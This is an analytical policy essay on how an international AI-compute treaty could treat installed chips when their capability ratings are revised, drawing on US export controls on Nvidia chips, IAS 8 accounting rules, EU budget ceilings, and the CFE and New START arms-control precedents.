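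### What happened to the chips already in China

In its long explanation of the 2023 rule, the bureau didn't order a recall of any chips that Nvidia had already delivered. A company in China that had bought A800s that summer could keep using them. In effect, the bureau grandfathered those chips, though it never described it that way.

Owners of chips already installed did face restrictions, because the licence requirement covers transfers within a country as well as exports. A company that wanted to pass its A800s to another firm in China would generally need US authorisation. The bureau counts sending a machine to a repair shop or warehouse as a transfer, because the other firm is then using it, even if only to repair or store it. A technician's visit to the owner's building does not count. The bureau did allow owners to send equipment to a repair centre if it had arrived without a licence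 requirement, as the A800s had, and no other restriction applied. This is close to the version of grandfathering that ends on sale, with an exception for repairs. It is doubtful how well US officials could enforce these rules inside China.

The bureau was less generous for the most sensitive uses. One commenter asked it to allow servicing and spare parts for equipment lawfully exported before October 2022 and now used in Chinese supercomputing or advanced chipmaking. The bureau refused, arguing that such equipment needs parts to keep running and that the bureau no longer wanted to support these uses. Parties to a treaty could similarly let old chips keep their rating but forbid replacement parts, so that the exempt stock shrinks faster. With a failure rate as low as 0.45 per cent a year, though, the stock would still shrink slowly.

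### Orders ahead of the rule

When a commenter asked for longer notice, the bureau answered that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. It gave about 30 days' notice for most of the 2023 rule, from 17 October to 17 November.

The government then cut the month's notice to six days for several Nvidia products, including the A800 and H800. On 23 October it told the company that the controls on them were "effective immediately", as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reported. Orders that Nvidia hadn't yet shipped now needed a licence. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, expected no meaningful near-term effect on results because demand elsewhere was so strong, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*.

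It is harder to say how many chips Chinese companies bought because they expected the rule. DailyAI's *New US AI hardware export bans to come into effect immediately* puts their orders for the two chips in the billions of dollars. But AI companies everywhere were buying all the chips they could get in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, so Chinese companies would have placed many of these orders anyway. The bureau's decision to cut the notice period shows that it feared a rush of deliveries, but not how large that rush was.

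At least some of the stock proved very useful. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, using about 2.8 million chip-hours, or eight weeks on the whole cluster. DeepSeek presumably got the chips before the rule changed, since Nvidia needed a licence to ship them to China afterwards. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that overlapped much of the communication between chips with their calculations, which reduced the disadvantage of the slower links.

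V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, more than three times the limit on training runs in the Scher draft.

Suppose a treaty had copied the 2022 test and given no units to a chip that passed it. The 2,048 H800s would have counted as zero. When the parties dropped the transfer-rate condition, each would have been rated as one H100 based on its speed. But if the treaty grandfathered chips by serial number, the cluster would still have counted as zero when DeepSeek trained V3, even though it was 128 times the size at which the Scher draft requires a cluster to be declared and monitored. The H20 presents the same problem, also because the revision was large and the manufacturer had designed the chip to fit just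 under the old test. A treaty could reasonably refuse to protect such chips. There is a better case for protecting Y's 910Cs, because Huawei gained nothing under the old rating by giving them more memory bandwidth.

### An export rule has no total

The US case is only partial evidence about chips that change status after delivery, because export controls apply to sales and a treaty cap applies to holdings. The bureau kept no count of China's chips, so its rule worked without addressing the A800s already there. A treaty body has to assign a number to every chip in the register, and if it doesn't say which rating applies to installed chips, the parties will disagree about it.

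For the same reason, a Chinese company's old A800s did not affect what it could buy next. Its 2024 licence application would have faced the same test whether it owned none or 50,000. Under the cap, each 910C that Y keeps at the old rating leaves it 0.08 units more room for other chips. Grandfathering therefore affects future purchases under a cap, whereas under the export rule it affected only past ones.

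China had not agreed to the US controls either, so it couldn't argue that the bureau had broken a bargain by changing the test, and the bureau didn't need China's consent to change the test again. Y has a stronger argument about reliance because it accepted the cap and the rating in exchange for similar limits on X.

The incentive to buy early was also much greater in the US case. A Chinese company that missed the October 2023 deadline might never get another H800, and no cap limited how many it could order before then. If Y misses its deadline, it can still buy 910Cs the next day, though each one uses 0.08 units more of its allowance. Even before the deadline, Y has room for only about 66,000.

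## Should the whole stock be recounted, and should the cap move with it?

A retroactive recount applies the new rating to every installed chip, rather than letting older chips keep their old rating. It puts Y's whole stock at 1,044,000 units on the first day. It is also easier to inspect than grandfathering, because nobody needs to know when a chip arrived. But a recount alone doesn't determine whether Y has to give anything up, because the parties can move the cap at the same time.

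### Running the recount

The treaty body first picks a reference date and freezes the registers as they stood that day. Otherwise a chip moving between two countries could appear in both registers or in neither. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make a freeze practical, because parties must give 14 days' notice of any transfer and wait for the technical body to approve it. The technical body could approve no transfers for a few days around the reference date. Chips already in transit would need a separate rule, such as counting for the sender until the receiver confirms arrival.

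The body should correct known errors before it applies the new ratings. Suppose Y finds during the recount that it left 5,000 Ascends off its register. Adding them at the old rating corrects the error and raises Y's total by 3,950 units. Applying the new rating to all 1,205,000 chips then adds another 96,400 units, which are due to the revision. The other parties might give Y some time to deal with the 96,400 units but be much less patient about the 3,950, so the body should record the two amounts separately.

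The body then applies the new ratings and publishes the old and new totals side by side. If it also publishes its count of each chip model, or at least shares it with the parties, anyone with those counts can recalculate the totals.

Finally, the body restates earlier declarations at the new rating. Suppose Y had 1,000,000 Ascends a year before the recount and declared them as 790,000 units. If that figure were compared with the new total of 1,044,000, Y's stock would appear to have grown by 32 per cent. The restated figure is 870,000, which gives growth of 20 per cent, the actual increase in the number of chips.

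Restated figures could also make Y look as if it had broken the treaty when it hadn't. Under the new rating, Y passed 1,000,000 units when it had about 1,149,000 Ascends, perhaps months before anyone proposed the revision. The treaty should therefore specify that restated figures are for comparison only, and that compliance on any past date depends on the ratings in force at the time.

The EU did something similar when it recalculated its members' emission limits. It kept the limits for past years because governments could no longer change their policies for those years, according to the European Commission's draft *Commission Decision of XXX amending Decision 2013/162/EU* (2017). It recalculated the later limits for every country, including those that had not passed the 1 per cent threshold.

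### Policy, estimate or error

Companies also have to decide how far back to apply a change in their accounts. Many countries use the IFRS Foundation's *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements* (IAS 8), under which the answer depends on what has changed.

| What changed | Treatment of past figures | Possible example in a chip register |
|---|---|---|
| An accounting policy, meaning a rule or basis for preparing the accounts | Restated as if the new policy had always applied | The rating covers speed and memory instead of speed alone |
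| An accounting estimate, meaning an amount that has some measurement uncertainty | Left as they were | A better test gives a slightly different bandwidth for the 910C |
| An error, meaning a failure to use reliable information available at the time | Restated as if the error had never happened | Someone copied a chip's bandwidth wrongly from its data sheet |

Suppose a company buys a machine for $100,000 and expects it to last ten years, so it records an expense of $10,000 a year. After four years it learns that the machine will last only three more. This is a change of estimate, so it leaves the first four years alone and spreads the remaining $60,000 over the next three, at $20,000 a year. If it had known from the start that such machines last seven years and ignored this, it would have made an error and would have to restate the earlier accounts.

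It can be hard to tell whether a new chip rating is a change of policy or a change of estimate. Under IAS 8, a change in the measurement basis is a change of policy, but a change in a measurement technique or an input is a change of estimate. If the treaty defines a rating as a chip's peak speed, adding memory to the rating changes the basis. If it defines a rating as the chip's capacity to train AI models, with peak speed as the agreed way to estimate that capacity, adding memory only improves the technique. The parties could describe the same revision either way. When accountants can't tell a change of policy from a change of estimate, IAS 8 requires them to treat it as a change of estimate.

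The revision in the example looks more like a change of policy. Peak speed and bandwidth are published specifications, and the parties have changed which ones they count. A rating based on Epoch AI's inference index would be closer to an estimate, since the index models how much work a chip could do. Improving that model would be a change of estimate, but the original switch from peak speed to the index would still be a change of policy.

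Y's position today is the same whether the parties call the revision a change of policy or a change of estimate. When a change of estimate alters an asset's value, a company adjusts that value immediately, even if it bought the asset years earlier, but leaves its past accounts as they were. By analogy, Y's installed Ascends would count at 0.87 from the date of the revision under either label. The label would affect only whether last year's 790,000 was restated as 870,000.

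IAS 8 allows something like grandfathering. A new accounting standard can include transitional provisions that replace the usual restatement, and a company that can't work out the cumulative effect of a new policy may apply it from the earliest date it can. A chip treaty modelled on IAS 8 would require installed chips to be recounted by default, unless negotiators wrote in an exemption.

IAS 8 is stricter than it used to be. An earlier version let companies put the whole effect of a new policy into the current year's profit and leave previous years' figures unchanged. The IFRS Foundation records that the standard-setters saw removing this option as an important improvement. If a chip register worked the old way, Y's revision would appear as an increase of 96,000 units in a single quarter, and a reader who looked only at the totals might think Y had bought many new chips.

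A treaty that ignores small mistakes would also benefit from IAS 8's exception for deliberate ones. Under IAS 8, companies can leave an immaterial error uncorrected unless they made it on purpose to achieve a particular presentation. With the same exception in the treaty, a party that understated its chips' bandwidth by 1 per cent to stay under its cap would be breaking the rules, however small the effect on its total.

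### What the register must contain

The parties can recount the stock by arithmetic only if the register lists chips by model. If it listed only rated totals, Y's 948,000 units could be 1.2 million Ascends or about 416,000 B200s. Under the new rating, the Ascends would come to 1,044,000 units and breach the cap, while the B200s would come to 969,000 and would not. Inspectors would have to visit the data centres and count the chips to find out which Y had. That would settle today's total, but earlier declarations would probably have to stay as they were, because nobody could go back and count last year's chips.

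The register in the Scher draft would be good enough for most revisions. It lists chips by type and quantity and records the interconnects between them, which the body would need if it adopted a rating like Epoch AI's index. The register is updated every 90 days, so restating two years of history would mean revising about eight versions. The draft also requires new chips to be monitored from the fabrication of memory and logic to assembly. Those production records could supply details missing from the register, such as which type of memory went into a particular batch.

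However, the draft's register covers only clusters above the 16-H100 threshold. That is enough for a limit on clusters, but a national cap based on the register would miss every smaller set of chips. When a revision adds a memory test to the speed test, for example, an owner's 50 H20s become a covered cluster for the first time, and the register has no earlier entry to recount. A treaty with a national cap should register every accelerator from the start, or at least require new declarations with each revision.

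Serial numbers help the body check that no chip is counted twice, though the arithmetic doesn't use them. For US export controls, Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners, partly because it would expose inconsistencies between different companies' reports. They estimate that confirming locations by signal delay would cost less than $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, very little compared with the cost of the chips. This method works only for chips that are installed and connected, so inspectors would still have to count chips in warehouses by hand on the reference date.

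Inspectors could check a random sample of the installed chips instead of all of them. If they check about 300 entries and find them all correct, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the entries are wrong. But this tests only the chips on the list, so a recount could pass and still leave out a hidden data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten found a location registry in seven of their eight proposals, yet they also report that Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them. Inspectors with legal powers should do better than researchers using public sources, but they would have little experience to draw on, since Ansari notes that none of the EU, the UK and the US has an independent technical way to verify the computing figures that companies report.

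### What to do with the cap

IAS 8 doesn't help with the cap, because a company's accounts have no legal maximum. The parties could leave the cap at 1,000,000 units or rebase it so that it is about as strict as before. The table compares four possibilities.

| Treatment of the cap | X's cap | Y's cap | X's headroom | Y's headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the revision | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 116,000 | 52,000 |
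| Left alone | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 101,000 | −44,000 |
| Each rebased by its own ratio | 1,017,000 | 1,101,000 | 118,000 | 57,000 |
| Both rebased by the joint ratio | 1,061,000 | 1,061,000 | 162,000 | 17,000 |
| Both rebased by the higher ratio | 1,101,000 | 1,101,000 | 202,000 | 57,000 |

Y is in breach only because the treaty uses the H100 as its unit, so leaving the cap alone is not neutral. As the original example showed, if the unit were the 910C, the same revision would put nobody over the cap, and Y would still have room for about 66,000 more Ascends.

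Under the **own-ratio** method, the parties multiply each country's cap by the ratio of its new total to its old one. X's total rose by a factor of 1.017 and Y's by 1.101, so their caps become about 1,017,000 and 1,101,000. Y still has room for 66,000 Ascends, and no country loses anything on the day of the change. The EU's recalculated emission limits worked similarly, since each country's new limit came from its own revised inventory.

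This rule leaves Y's cap 84,000 units higher than X's, even if Y later changes its chips. Before the revision, each country could have filled its cap with about 439,000 B200s. Afterwards, Y could replace its Ascends with about 473,000 B200s, while X could have only about 436,000. Y would have gained a permanent advantage from the chips it owned on the reference date. If countries knew the rule in advance, they would try to hold as many chips with rising ratings as possible on that date and swap them later. The rule also cannot be applied to a country with no chips yet, like the latecomer Z, because it has no totals from which to calculate a ratio.

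**Joint ratio.** The parties can instead add up everyone's holdings and multiply every cap by the change in the sum:

$$j = \frac{899{,}000 + 1{,}044{,}000}{884{,}000 + 948{,}000} = 1.061$$

Both caps become about 1,061,000, and both countries comply. Together they use 91.6 per cent of their combined caps both before and after the revision. The result also depends much less on the choice of unit. Y ends up with room for roughly 20,000 more Ascends whether the unit is the H100 or the 910C. The figure varies by a few thousand because the averaging formula weights speed and bandwidth slightly differently in each case.

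X's headroom grows by 46,000 units although its own chips barely changed in value, while Y loses about two thirds of its headroom. Y may object that it is losing headroom because of a change it didn't ask for. X can answer that Y was using more of the agreed capability than anyone realised.

The EU's budget rules contain a close parallel. The EU limits the money it can collect from its members each year to a percentage of their combined gross national income. The Council of the EU's *Decision 2014/335* (2014) set the ceiling at 1.23 per cent, using an older system of national accounts. Under the new system the figure became 1.20 per cent, as a budget document on Parlementaire Monitor shows. The percentage fell because measured income rose and the switch was meant to leave the amount of money unchanged. Individual countries could still gain or lose, because part of what each pays depends on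 its own national income. A country whose measured income rose more than average would owe a larger share of that part, much as Y gives up headroom to X.

Calculating a joint ratio also requires data from every party. The 2014 decision, as EUR-Lex reproduces it, called for new ceilings once all the members had submitted figures under the new accounts. In a chip treaty, a party that expected to lose from rebasing could delay it by submitting its recount late. To avoid this delay, the body could use the last complete register for any party that missed the deadline.

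Nor does a joint ratio guarantee that everyone complies. If Y's total rises by a factor of $b$, Y stays within the new cap only if

$$\frac{H_Y}{C} \le \frac{j}{b}$$

In the example $j/b$ is 0.963, and Y was using 94.8 per cent of its cap, so it just fits under the new one. With 1,230,000 Ascend chips instead of 1,200,000, Y would have gone from about 28,000 units under the old cap to about 9,000 over the new one. The result also depends on which countries are in the treaty. With three countries like X and one like Y, the joint ratio would be only 1.039, and Y would end up about 5,000 units over its new cap without buying any more chips.

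When a revision is large, this method can hardly be said to keep the old bargain. Under the either-or memory test, which counts the larger of a country's speed and memory totals, Y's holdings double to 1,920,000 units and X's stay at 884,000, giving a joint ratio of 1.53. Y would be 389,000 units over the new cap and would have to remove about 243,000 Ascends, while X's headroom would grow from 116,000 to 647,000 units.

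Raising both caps by the higher ratio, Y's 1.101, keeps them equal, and neither country loses any room. But the combined cap rises by 10 per cent while the combined stock has risen by only 6 per cent, so the treaty becomes looser without anyone having argued for that. Over several revisions, the loosening could become large.

### Why the parties can't keep everything

When the two countries' totals change by different ratios, no formula can keep the caps equal and also leave each country with the same proportional headroom.

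Let both countries start with the cap $C$, and let the recount multiply X's holdings $H_X$ by $a$ and Y's holdings $H_Y$ by $b$. A country's proportional headroom is the unused share of its cap, or $1 - H/C$. For X to keep the same proportional headroom under a new cap $C'_X$, we need

$$1 - \frac{aH_X}{C'_X} = 1 - \frac{H_X}{C}$$

which gives $C'_X = aC$. In the same way, Y's new cap has to be $C'_Y = bC$. The two are equal only if $a = b$. In the example $a$ is 1.017 and $b$ is 1.101, so the parties have to give up either equal caps or equal proportional headroom.

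The same proof applies if the countries began with unequal caps in an agreed proportion, such as five to three, because the new caps keep that proportion only if $a = b$. Measuring headroom in units instead of as a share doesn't help much either, because keeping exactly 116,000 and 52,000 units free would require a cap of 1,015,000 for X and 1,096,000 for Y. The caps would be equal only if the revision had added the same number of units to both countries' counts.

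For a revision of this size, equal caps seem more worth keeping than headroom. They are probably what X and Y bargained for, and they don't depend on what either country owned on a particular day. Headroom changes every time a country buys or retires a chip. Still, this argument won't convince a government that has already signed contracts for the next 50,000 chips.

### Does rebasing defeat the purpose?

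X might object to raising Y's cap at all. The parties added memory to the rating because peak speed had missed something that matters. They have now found that Y has more capability than they thought, and they are raising the cap to fit it. X might argue that there was no point in measuring again if a country could keep its chips whatever the result.

The parties could decide separately how to measure the chips and how strict the limit should be. They would first use a formula to rebase the cap to 1,061,000. Anyone who thought the existing stocks were too dangerous could then propose a 5.7 per cent cut, back to 1,000,000. The final number would be the same as if they had left the cap alone, but the parties would know that they were voting for a cut and how large it was, and the result would no longer depend on the choice of unit.

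The EU has separate procedures for adjusting its budget ceiling to a change in measurement and for raising it for other reasons. Under the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2020/2053* (2020), if a change in the accounting rules significantly alters measured national income, the Commission recalculates the ceiling by itself, using a set formula. The same decision also raised the ceiling from 1.20 to 1.40 per cent, for reasons unrelated to accounting methods. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *EU revenue in 2019* (2021) mentions the EU's smaller combined income after Brexit and the uncertain outlook during the pandemic. Every member state had to approve the increase before it could take effect.

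How well rebasing works for chips depends on where the cap came from. If X and Y settled on 1,000,000 units because it was a round number both could accept, rebasing preserves their bargain. But some limits come from an estimate of danger. The Scher draft's limit of 16 H100s, for example, rests on a training time of about a week. New tests might show that a chip trains models twice as fast as its rating implied. If the treaty body doubled the chip's rating and then doubled the cluster limit to match, an unmonitored cluster of those chips could do the same training in half a week. The body should recalculate the limit from the training time instead of rebasing it.

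Separating the decisions still gives one side some advantage, depending on the default. If the cap rises automatically and lowering it takes a vote, Y starts in compliance and X has to persuade the others to tighten the limit. If the cap stays put, Y starts in breach and has to ask for relief. The parties would find it easier to agree on a default when they sign the treaty, because neither side yet knows whose chips a later revision will favour. They could also limit automatic rebasing, for instance by requiring a fresh negotiation whenever two countries' totals change by ratios more than 10 per cent apart. The averaged rating would stay within that threshold, with ratios of 1.017 and 1.101, but the either-or memory test would far exceed it.

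## What happens to a country that a revision pushes over its cap?

If the parties recount every chip and don't change the cap, Y has 1,044,000 units, which is 44,000 over the cap of 1,000,000. Y was 52,000 units under the cap at the last count and has bought no chips since. The parties have to decide whether Y has broken the treaty and what it must do about the excess.

### Is Y in breach?

What happens depends first on how the treaty words the limit. If it forbids a party to acquire chips that would take it over the cap, Y has done nothing wrong, because each purchase kept it within the cap under the ratings at the time. If it forbids a party to hold more than the cap, Y is in breach as soon as the new rating takes effect, unless the negotiators have added a rule for revisions. Arms control treaties usually limit what a country holds. The OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on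 Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999), a rewrite of the CFE treaty that never entered into force, would have obliged each party to "limit and, as necessary, reduce" its weapons to its national ceiling.

They could decide not to add one and treat Y's excess as an **immediate breach**. The cap would then apply without exception, and nobody would have to judge Y's motives. But Scher and colleagues expect that parties might have to disable the chips of a country that persists in violating their draft treaty, and X could put Y in breach, the first step toward that, just by winning an argument about memory. Y would protect itself by blocking revisions or by keeping a large reserve. To stay within the cap after this revision, it would have had to keep its total below about 908,000 units under the old rating, leaving 92,000 unused. And if countries regularly fall into breach without doing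 anything, an accusation of breach will carry less weight against a country that has cheated.

A second possibility is an **excused excess with a duty to reduce**. Y would not be in breach, but it could add no chips while it was over the cap and would have to get back under by a set date. It would be in breach if it bought more chips or missed the date. The excuse should cover only what the revision caused. Let $H_{\text{old}}$ and $H_{\text{new}}$ be the value of the same registered chips under the two ratings. For a country over its cap $C$ after the revision, the excused excess is

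$$E = \min(H_{\text{new}} - C,\; H_{\text{new}} - H_{\text{old}})$$

For Y this is the smaller of 44,000 and 96,000, so the whole excess of 44,000 qualifies. If Y had already been 10,000 units over the cap under the old rating, the recount would raise its total to about 1,112,000. The revision would account for 102,000 units of the excess, and Y would still be responsible for the other 10,000.

The parties could also **wait until the next period to apply the new ratings**, as the Kyoto Protocol did with new warming potentials. Y would then have little reason to oppose an honest revision. But the old ratings would still apply to purchases, so Y could use up its remaining headroom and begin the next period about 101,000 units over its cap. X would have to accept, perhaps for years, an official total that both sides knew was too low.

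Excusing the excess seems the fairest of these options, since it means a government is accused of breach only for its own actions. It works only if Y has a practical way to get back under the cap and the other parties can check that it has done so.

### Six ways to remove 44,000 units

| Route | What Y does | How inspectors check | How easily Y could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retire chips | Destroys about 50,600 Ascends, 4.2 per cent of its stock | They watch the destruction and record serial numbers | It can't |
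| Slow chips down | Cuts every Ascend's memory bandwidth by about 8 per cent, or its speed by just under 10 per cent | They test running chips, again and again | Quickly, if the limit is in firmware |
| Sell chips abroad | Ships about 50,600 Ascends to a party with room | They check serial numbers at both ends | By shipping them back, which takes weeks |
| Store chips under seal | Switches off and seals about 50,600 Ascends | They inspect the seals and the camera footage | Within days, though a broken seal would show |
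| Buy or borrow headroom | Persuades X to lower its own cap by 44,000 | They check only the paperwork | Nothing to undo, but a loan ends |
| Obtain a waiver | Adds no chips until the waiver expires | They check the register as usual | Nothing to undo, since Y keeps every chip |

If Y chooses retirement, it should start with the chips that no longer work. Under Article V of the Scher draft, these stay in the count until the technical body certifies their destruction, so Y's register may include many dead Ascends. At the US supercomputing centre's failure rate of 0.45 per cent a year, about 16,200 chips, or 14,000 units, would fail in three years. Scrapping them would remove nearly a third of Y's excess. The draft forbids owners to destroy chips without oversight or to salvage parts without permission. The salvage rule matters because memory from a scrapped chip might otherwise end up in a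 new one.

**Slowing chips down** would spread the loss over Y's whole stock. Y needs to lower its average rating from 0.87 to about 0.83. It can't remove an Ascend's memory, but it could use firmware to slow the memory from 3.2 terabytes per second to roughly 2.95. It could also reduce the arithmetic speed instead, and would naturally choose whichever it needed less. If arithmetic speed limits most of Y's work, lowering the memory bandwidth would hardly affect its output, whereas retiring 4.2 per cent of its chips would reduce its output by about 4.2 per cent. A rating that averages two properties therefore lets an owner shed units without losing much capability.

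Article VII of the draft lets the technical body limit chips' speed, memory bandwidth, numerical precision and links to other chips. These limits are meant to separate permitted work, such as running a finished model, from prohibited work, such as training a new one. The negotiators would need to add a clause to give slowed chips a lower rating, and they should be wary of lowering ratings for limits on precision. If Y blocked 16-bit arithmetic on some chips, the speed term in their rating would fall to zero, yet the chips might still be able to train models with 8-bit numbers. Slowing the links between chips can make large-scale training impractical, but it would not lower the chips' rating in the example, which ignores links.

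Inspectors can't see a firmware limit. Scher and colleagues think current chips probably have security flaws that would let owners bypass on-chip monitoring. Until better mechanisms exist, they would rely on inspectors who stay on site or on switching chips off. They adopt an earlier study's estimate that it would take two to five more years to develop mechanisms that could withstand a government cheating in secret. With a firmware limit, inspectors would also have to keep checking samples from all 1.2 million Ascends. If the country retired chips instead, inspectors would have to deal with only 50,600, and only once.

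Selling chips would be simpler. X could buy all 50,600 Ascends and still have only 943,000 units. Under the Scher draft, inspectors could watch the transfer, and the technical body would normally approve a sale to another party but refuse one to a country outside the treaty. Y would have to give up remote use of the chips as well as ownership. A sale between parties would not change their combined total, so it helps only if the treaty is meant to limit each country separately. Y might also get a poor price, because it would have to sell and would have few possible buyers.

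**Storage under seal** has limited support in earlier treaties. The adapted CFE treaty would have counted stored weapons toward a country's national ceiling, with a separate and sometimes lower ceiling for weapons in active units. A country could have raised its active ceiling by one tank only by lowering its national ceiling by four, unless another country gave up part of its own active ceiling. New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, also capped launchers that were out of use. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the aim was to stop either side from quickly bringing stored weapons into service. The Scher draft is just as strict, since surplus chips still count in full.

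Still, sealed chips could reasonably count for less than running ones, because inspectors can tell at a glance whether someone has opened a seal. Scher and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras at nuclear facilities. Y would need fewer than 3,000 seals for its 50,600 chips, even with twenty on each of Huawei's 384-chip systems. If a sealed chip counted at a quarter of its normal rating, Y would have to seal about 67,400 chips instead of 50,600 to reach the cap. The quarter that still counted would represent the risk that Y might one day switch the chips back on.

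**Buying headroom** from another country requires no change to any chip. Under the adapted CFE treaty, a country could have raised its ceiling if another lowered its own by the same amount in the same category of weapon, with 90 days' notice to all parties. In each five-year period, a country with a ceiling of 500 tanks could have added up to 100, and no country could have added more than 150 unless all the others agreed. If X lowered its chip cap by 44,000 units and Y raised its own by the same amount, X would still have 57,000 units of headroom and the combined cap would stay at 2,000,000.

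If the treaty has only two parties, Y can buy headroom only from X. X could charge almost as much as the 50,600 chips are worth to Y, because Y would otherwise have to give them up. A treaty with many members would have more sellers. Borrowing headroom would cost less than buying it, but Y would be over its cap again when the loan ended.

### Russia's waiver under the CFE treaty

A waiver lets the country keep everything in return for conditions and a deadline. Russia obtained one in 1996. It was over its limit because of where it had stationed its weapons, not because the treaty had changed how it counted them, so we can't use the case to decide whether a country in Y's position is at fault. The case does show how a group of governments dealt with an important member that exceeded a limit and wouldn't get back under it.

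Besides its overall ceilings, the CFE treaty limited how much ground equipment a country could have in the "flank zone", the northern and southern edges of the treaty area. Russia could have 1,300 tanks, 1,380 armoured vehicles and 1,680 artillery pieces there. The former Soviet republics agreed on these figures in 1992, but the zone dated from 1990, when the Soviet Union still existed, with different borders and security concerns.

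In September 1993 President Yeltsin asked to change the flank limits. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, Russia's ambassador argued that international law permits a country to suspend treaty obligations after a "radical change of circumstances". Turkey and Norway, which bordered the Russian districts in question, objected strongly, and most other governments preferred not to change the treaty. In December 1994 Russia sent troops into Chechnya, which lies in the flank zone. By the November 1995 deadline for all reductions, Russia had met its overall limits but not its flank limits, and the parties declared it non-compliant.

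By then NATO had already proposed a compromise. The Los Angeles Times' *Allies Alter Treaty to Save It, Letting Russia Keep More Tanks* described the allies that September as "making a virtue of necessity". Russia at first rejected the offer, but on 31 May 1996 all 30 parties adopted the Flank Document, which took some Russian and Ukrainian territory out of the zone. The original limits would apply to the smaller zone, and looser limits would apply to the whole original zone. In the table, the 1999 holdings in the smaller zone are approximate because they come from adding Russia's reported excess to its limits.

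| | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original zone: limit before the deal | 1,300 | 1,380 | 1,680 |
| Original zone: freeze from May 1996 | 1,897 | 4,397 | 2,422 |
| Original zone: limit from 31 May 1999 | 1,800 | 3,700 | 2,400 |
| Smaller zone: limit from 31 May 1999 | 1,300 | 1,380 | 1,680 |
| Smaller zone: Russian holdings in July 1999 | 1,560 | 2,880 | 1,880 |
| Smaller zone: limit in the adapted treaty | 1,300 | 2,140 | 1,680 |

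The freeze was set at the levels Russia had reported in January 1996, when it had more than three times as many armoured vehicles in the zone as the treaty allowed. In return for the relief, Russia agreed to provide data more often and to accept up to ten extra inspections a year. The parties also set separate limits on armoured vehicles in the districts they had taken out of the zone, so that Russia couldn't concentrate them all in one place.

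Russia's excess was not excused for the period before the deal took effect. In the U.S. Senate's *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997), the US government took the view that Russia "continues to exceed its maximum levels" even while it observed the freeze. The other parties tolerated the breach without giving up their right to call it one, which made sense because Russia had moved the equipment there itself.

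The deal, which came into force in May 1997, allowed Russia to use the treaty's provisions for reallocating quotas among countries and for stationing equipment temporarily outside its territory. Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine feared that Russia would pressure them into giving up their quotas or hosting its forces. *CFE 'Flank' Accord Enters into Force; Senate Warns Russia on Deployments* reports that the US Senate approved the deal only on condition that NATO affirmed the need for the four countries' "freely expressed consent". Letting countries use each other's spare quota carries the same risk in a chip treaty, since a powerful country over its cap might pressure a small neighbour into giving up its quota.

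Russia missed the deadline. Boese reports in *Russian Compliance With CFE 'Flank' Limit in Doubt* that it had exceeded even the freeze levels and asked the other parties to exempt the surplus equipment, arguing that it wasn't militarily usable. Russia's data for July 1999, reported in the Arms Control Association's *Russia Not in Compliance With CFE Flank Limits*, put it over all three limits in the smaller zone. In the original zone, it had about 3,940 armoured vehicles, some 460 fewer than in January 1996. That reduction was roughly two thirds of what it had promised there.

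By then the parties had already agreed to raise the limit for armoured vehicles in the smaller zone to 2,140 under the adapted treaty. This limit would not cover Russian vehicles stationed in Armenia, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine, and without those, Russia's holdings were already within it. At least 700 vehicles were thus left out of the comparison without being moved. NATO governments did not much want to press Russia over the old limit while they were negotiating a new one, and the White House had judged that Russia's earlier excess was not militarily significant.

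A new war in Chechnya delayed Russia's compliance again. In 2000 Russia promised to meet the looser limits of the adapted treaty once the situation there stabilised, the Arms Control Association (2000) reported. The US government said in the State Department's *Boucher Statement on Second Review Conference of CFE Treaty* (2001) that Russia was still over both the current and the adapted limits. Early in 2002 Russia declared that it had come down to exactly the adapted limits. NATO accepted this in July, despite some remaining uncertainties that Boese described in *NATO Accepts Russian CFE Compliance, But Wants More* (2002). That was three years after the deadline, and the adapted limit for armoured vehicles was 55 per cent higher than the one legally in force. Since the adapted treaty hadn't taken effect, Russia was still about 760 vehicles over the legal limit.

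The relief probably kept Russia in the treaty for several more years, and the extra inspections were valuable. But it did poorly at bringing Russia down to an agreed number, because each time Russia failed to meet a limit, the other parties negotiated an easier one with it. The Flank Document set a deadline but contained no agreed consequence for missing it.

### American bombers and launch tubes that stopped counting

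The United States got under a limit in the New START treaty, signed in 2010, by altering weapons without destroying them. The treaty allowed the United States and Russia each 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Both countries had to comply by February 2018.

The 1991 START treaty set demanding conditions for taking a weapon out of the count. According to the Congressional Research Service, an owner had to remove a submarine's missile launch tubes and the hull around them, and cut the tubes in two. The later New START treaty let the owner disable some of the tubes and leave them in place beside working ones. The owner could choose its own method, which the other side had no right to reject, and had to show the other side a converted tube next to an unconverted one just once.

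The United States disabled four tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines, 56 in all, by removing the gas generators that eject the missiles and bolting the covers shut. It also converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons. In February 2018 it declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, while Russia declared 779, the Arms Control Association reported. If the 97 disabled tubes and converted bombers had still counted, the US total would have been 897, 12 per cent over the limit of 800.

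Russia objected that it couldn't confirm that the converted weapons were incapable of nuclear use. It worried mainly that mechanics could put the missing parts back. The United States argued that the treaty didn't require conversions to be irreversible, and that Russian inspectors could return to check that the tubes and bombers were still disabled. Each side could cite the treaty, which required that the other party be able to confirm the results of a conversion but didn't say what should happen if that party remained unconvinced. In a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Acton and Vaddi judge that the United States chose its method in good faith but would probably have complained too if Russia had done the same.

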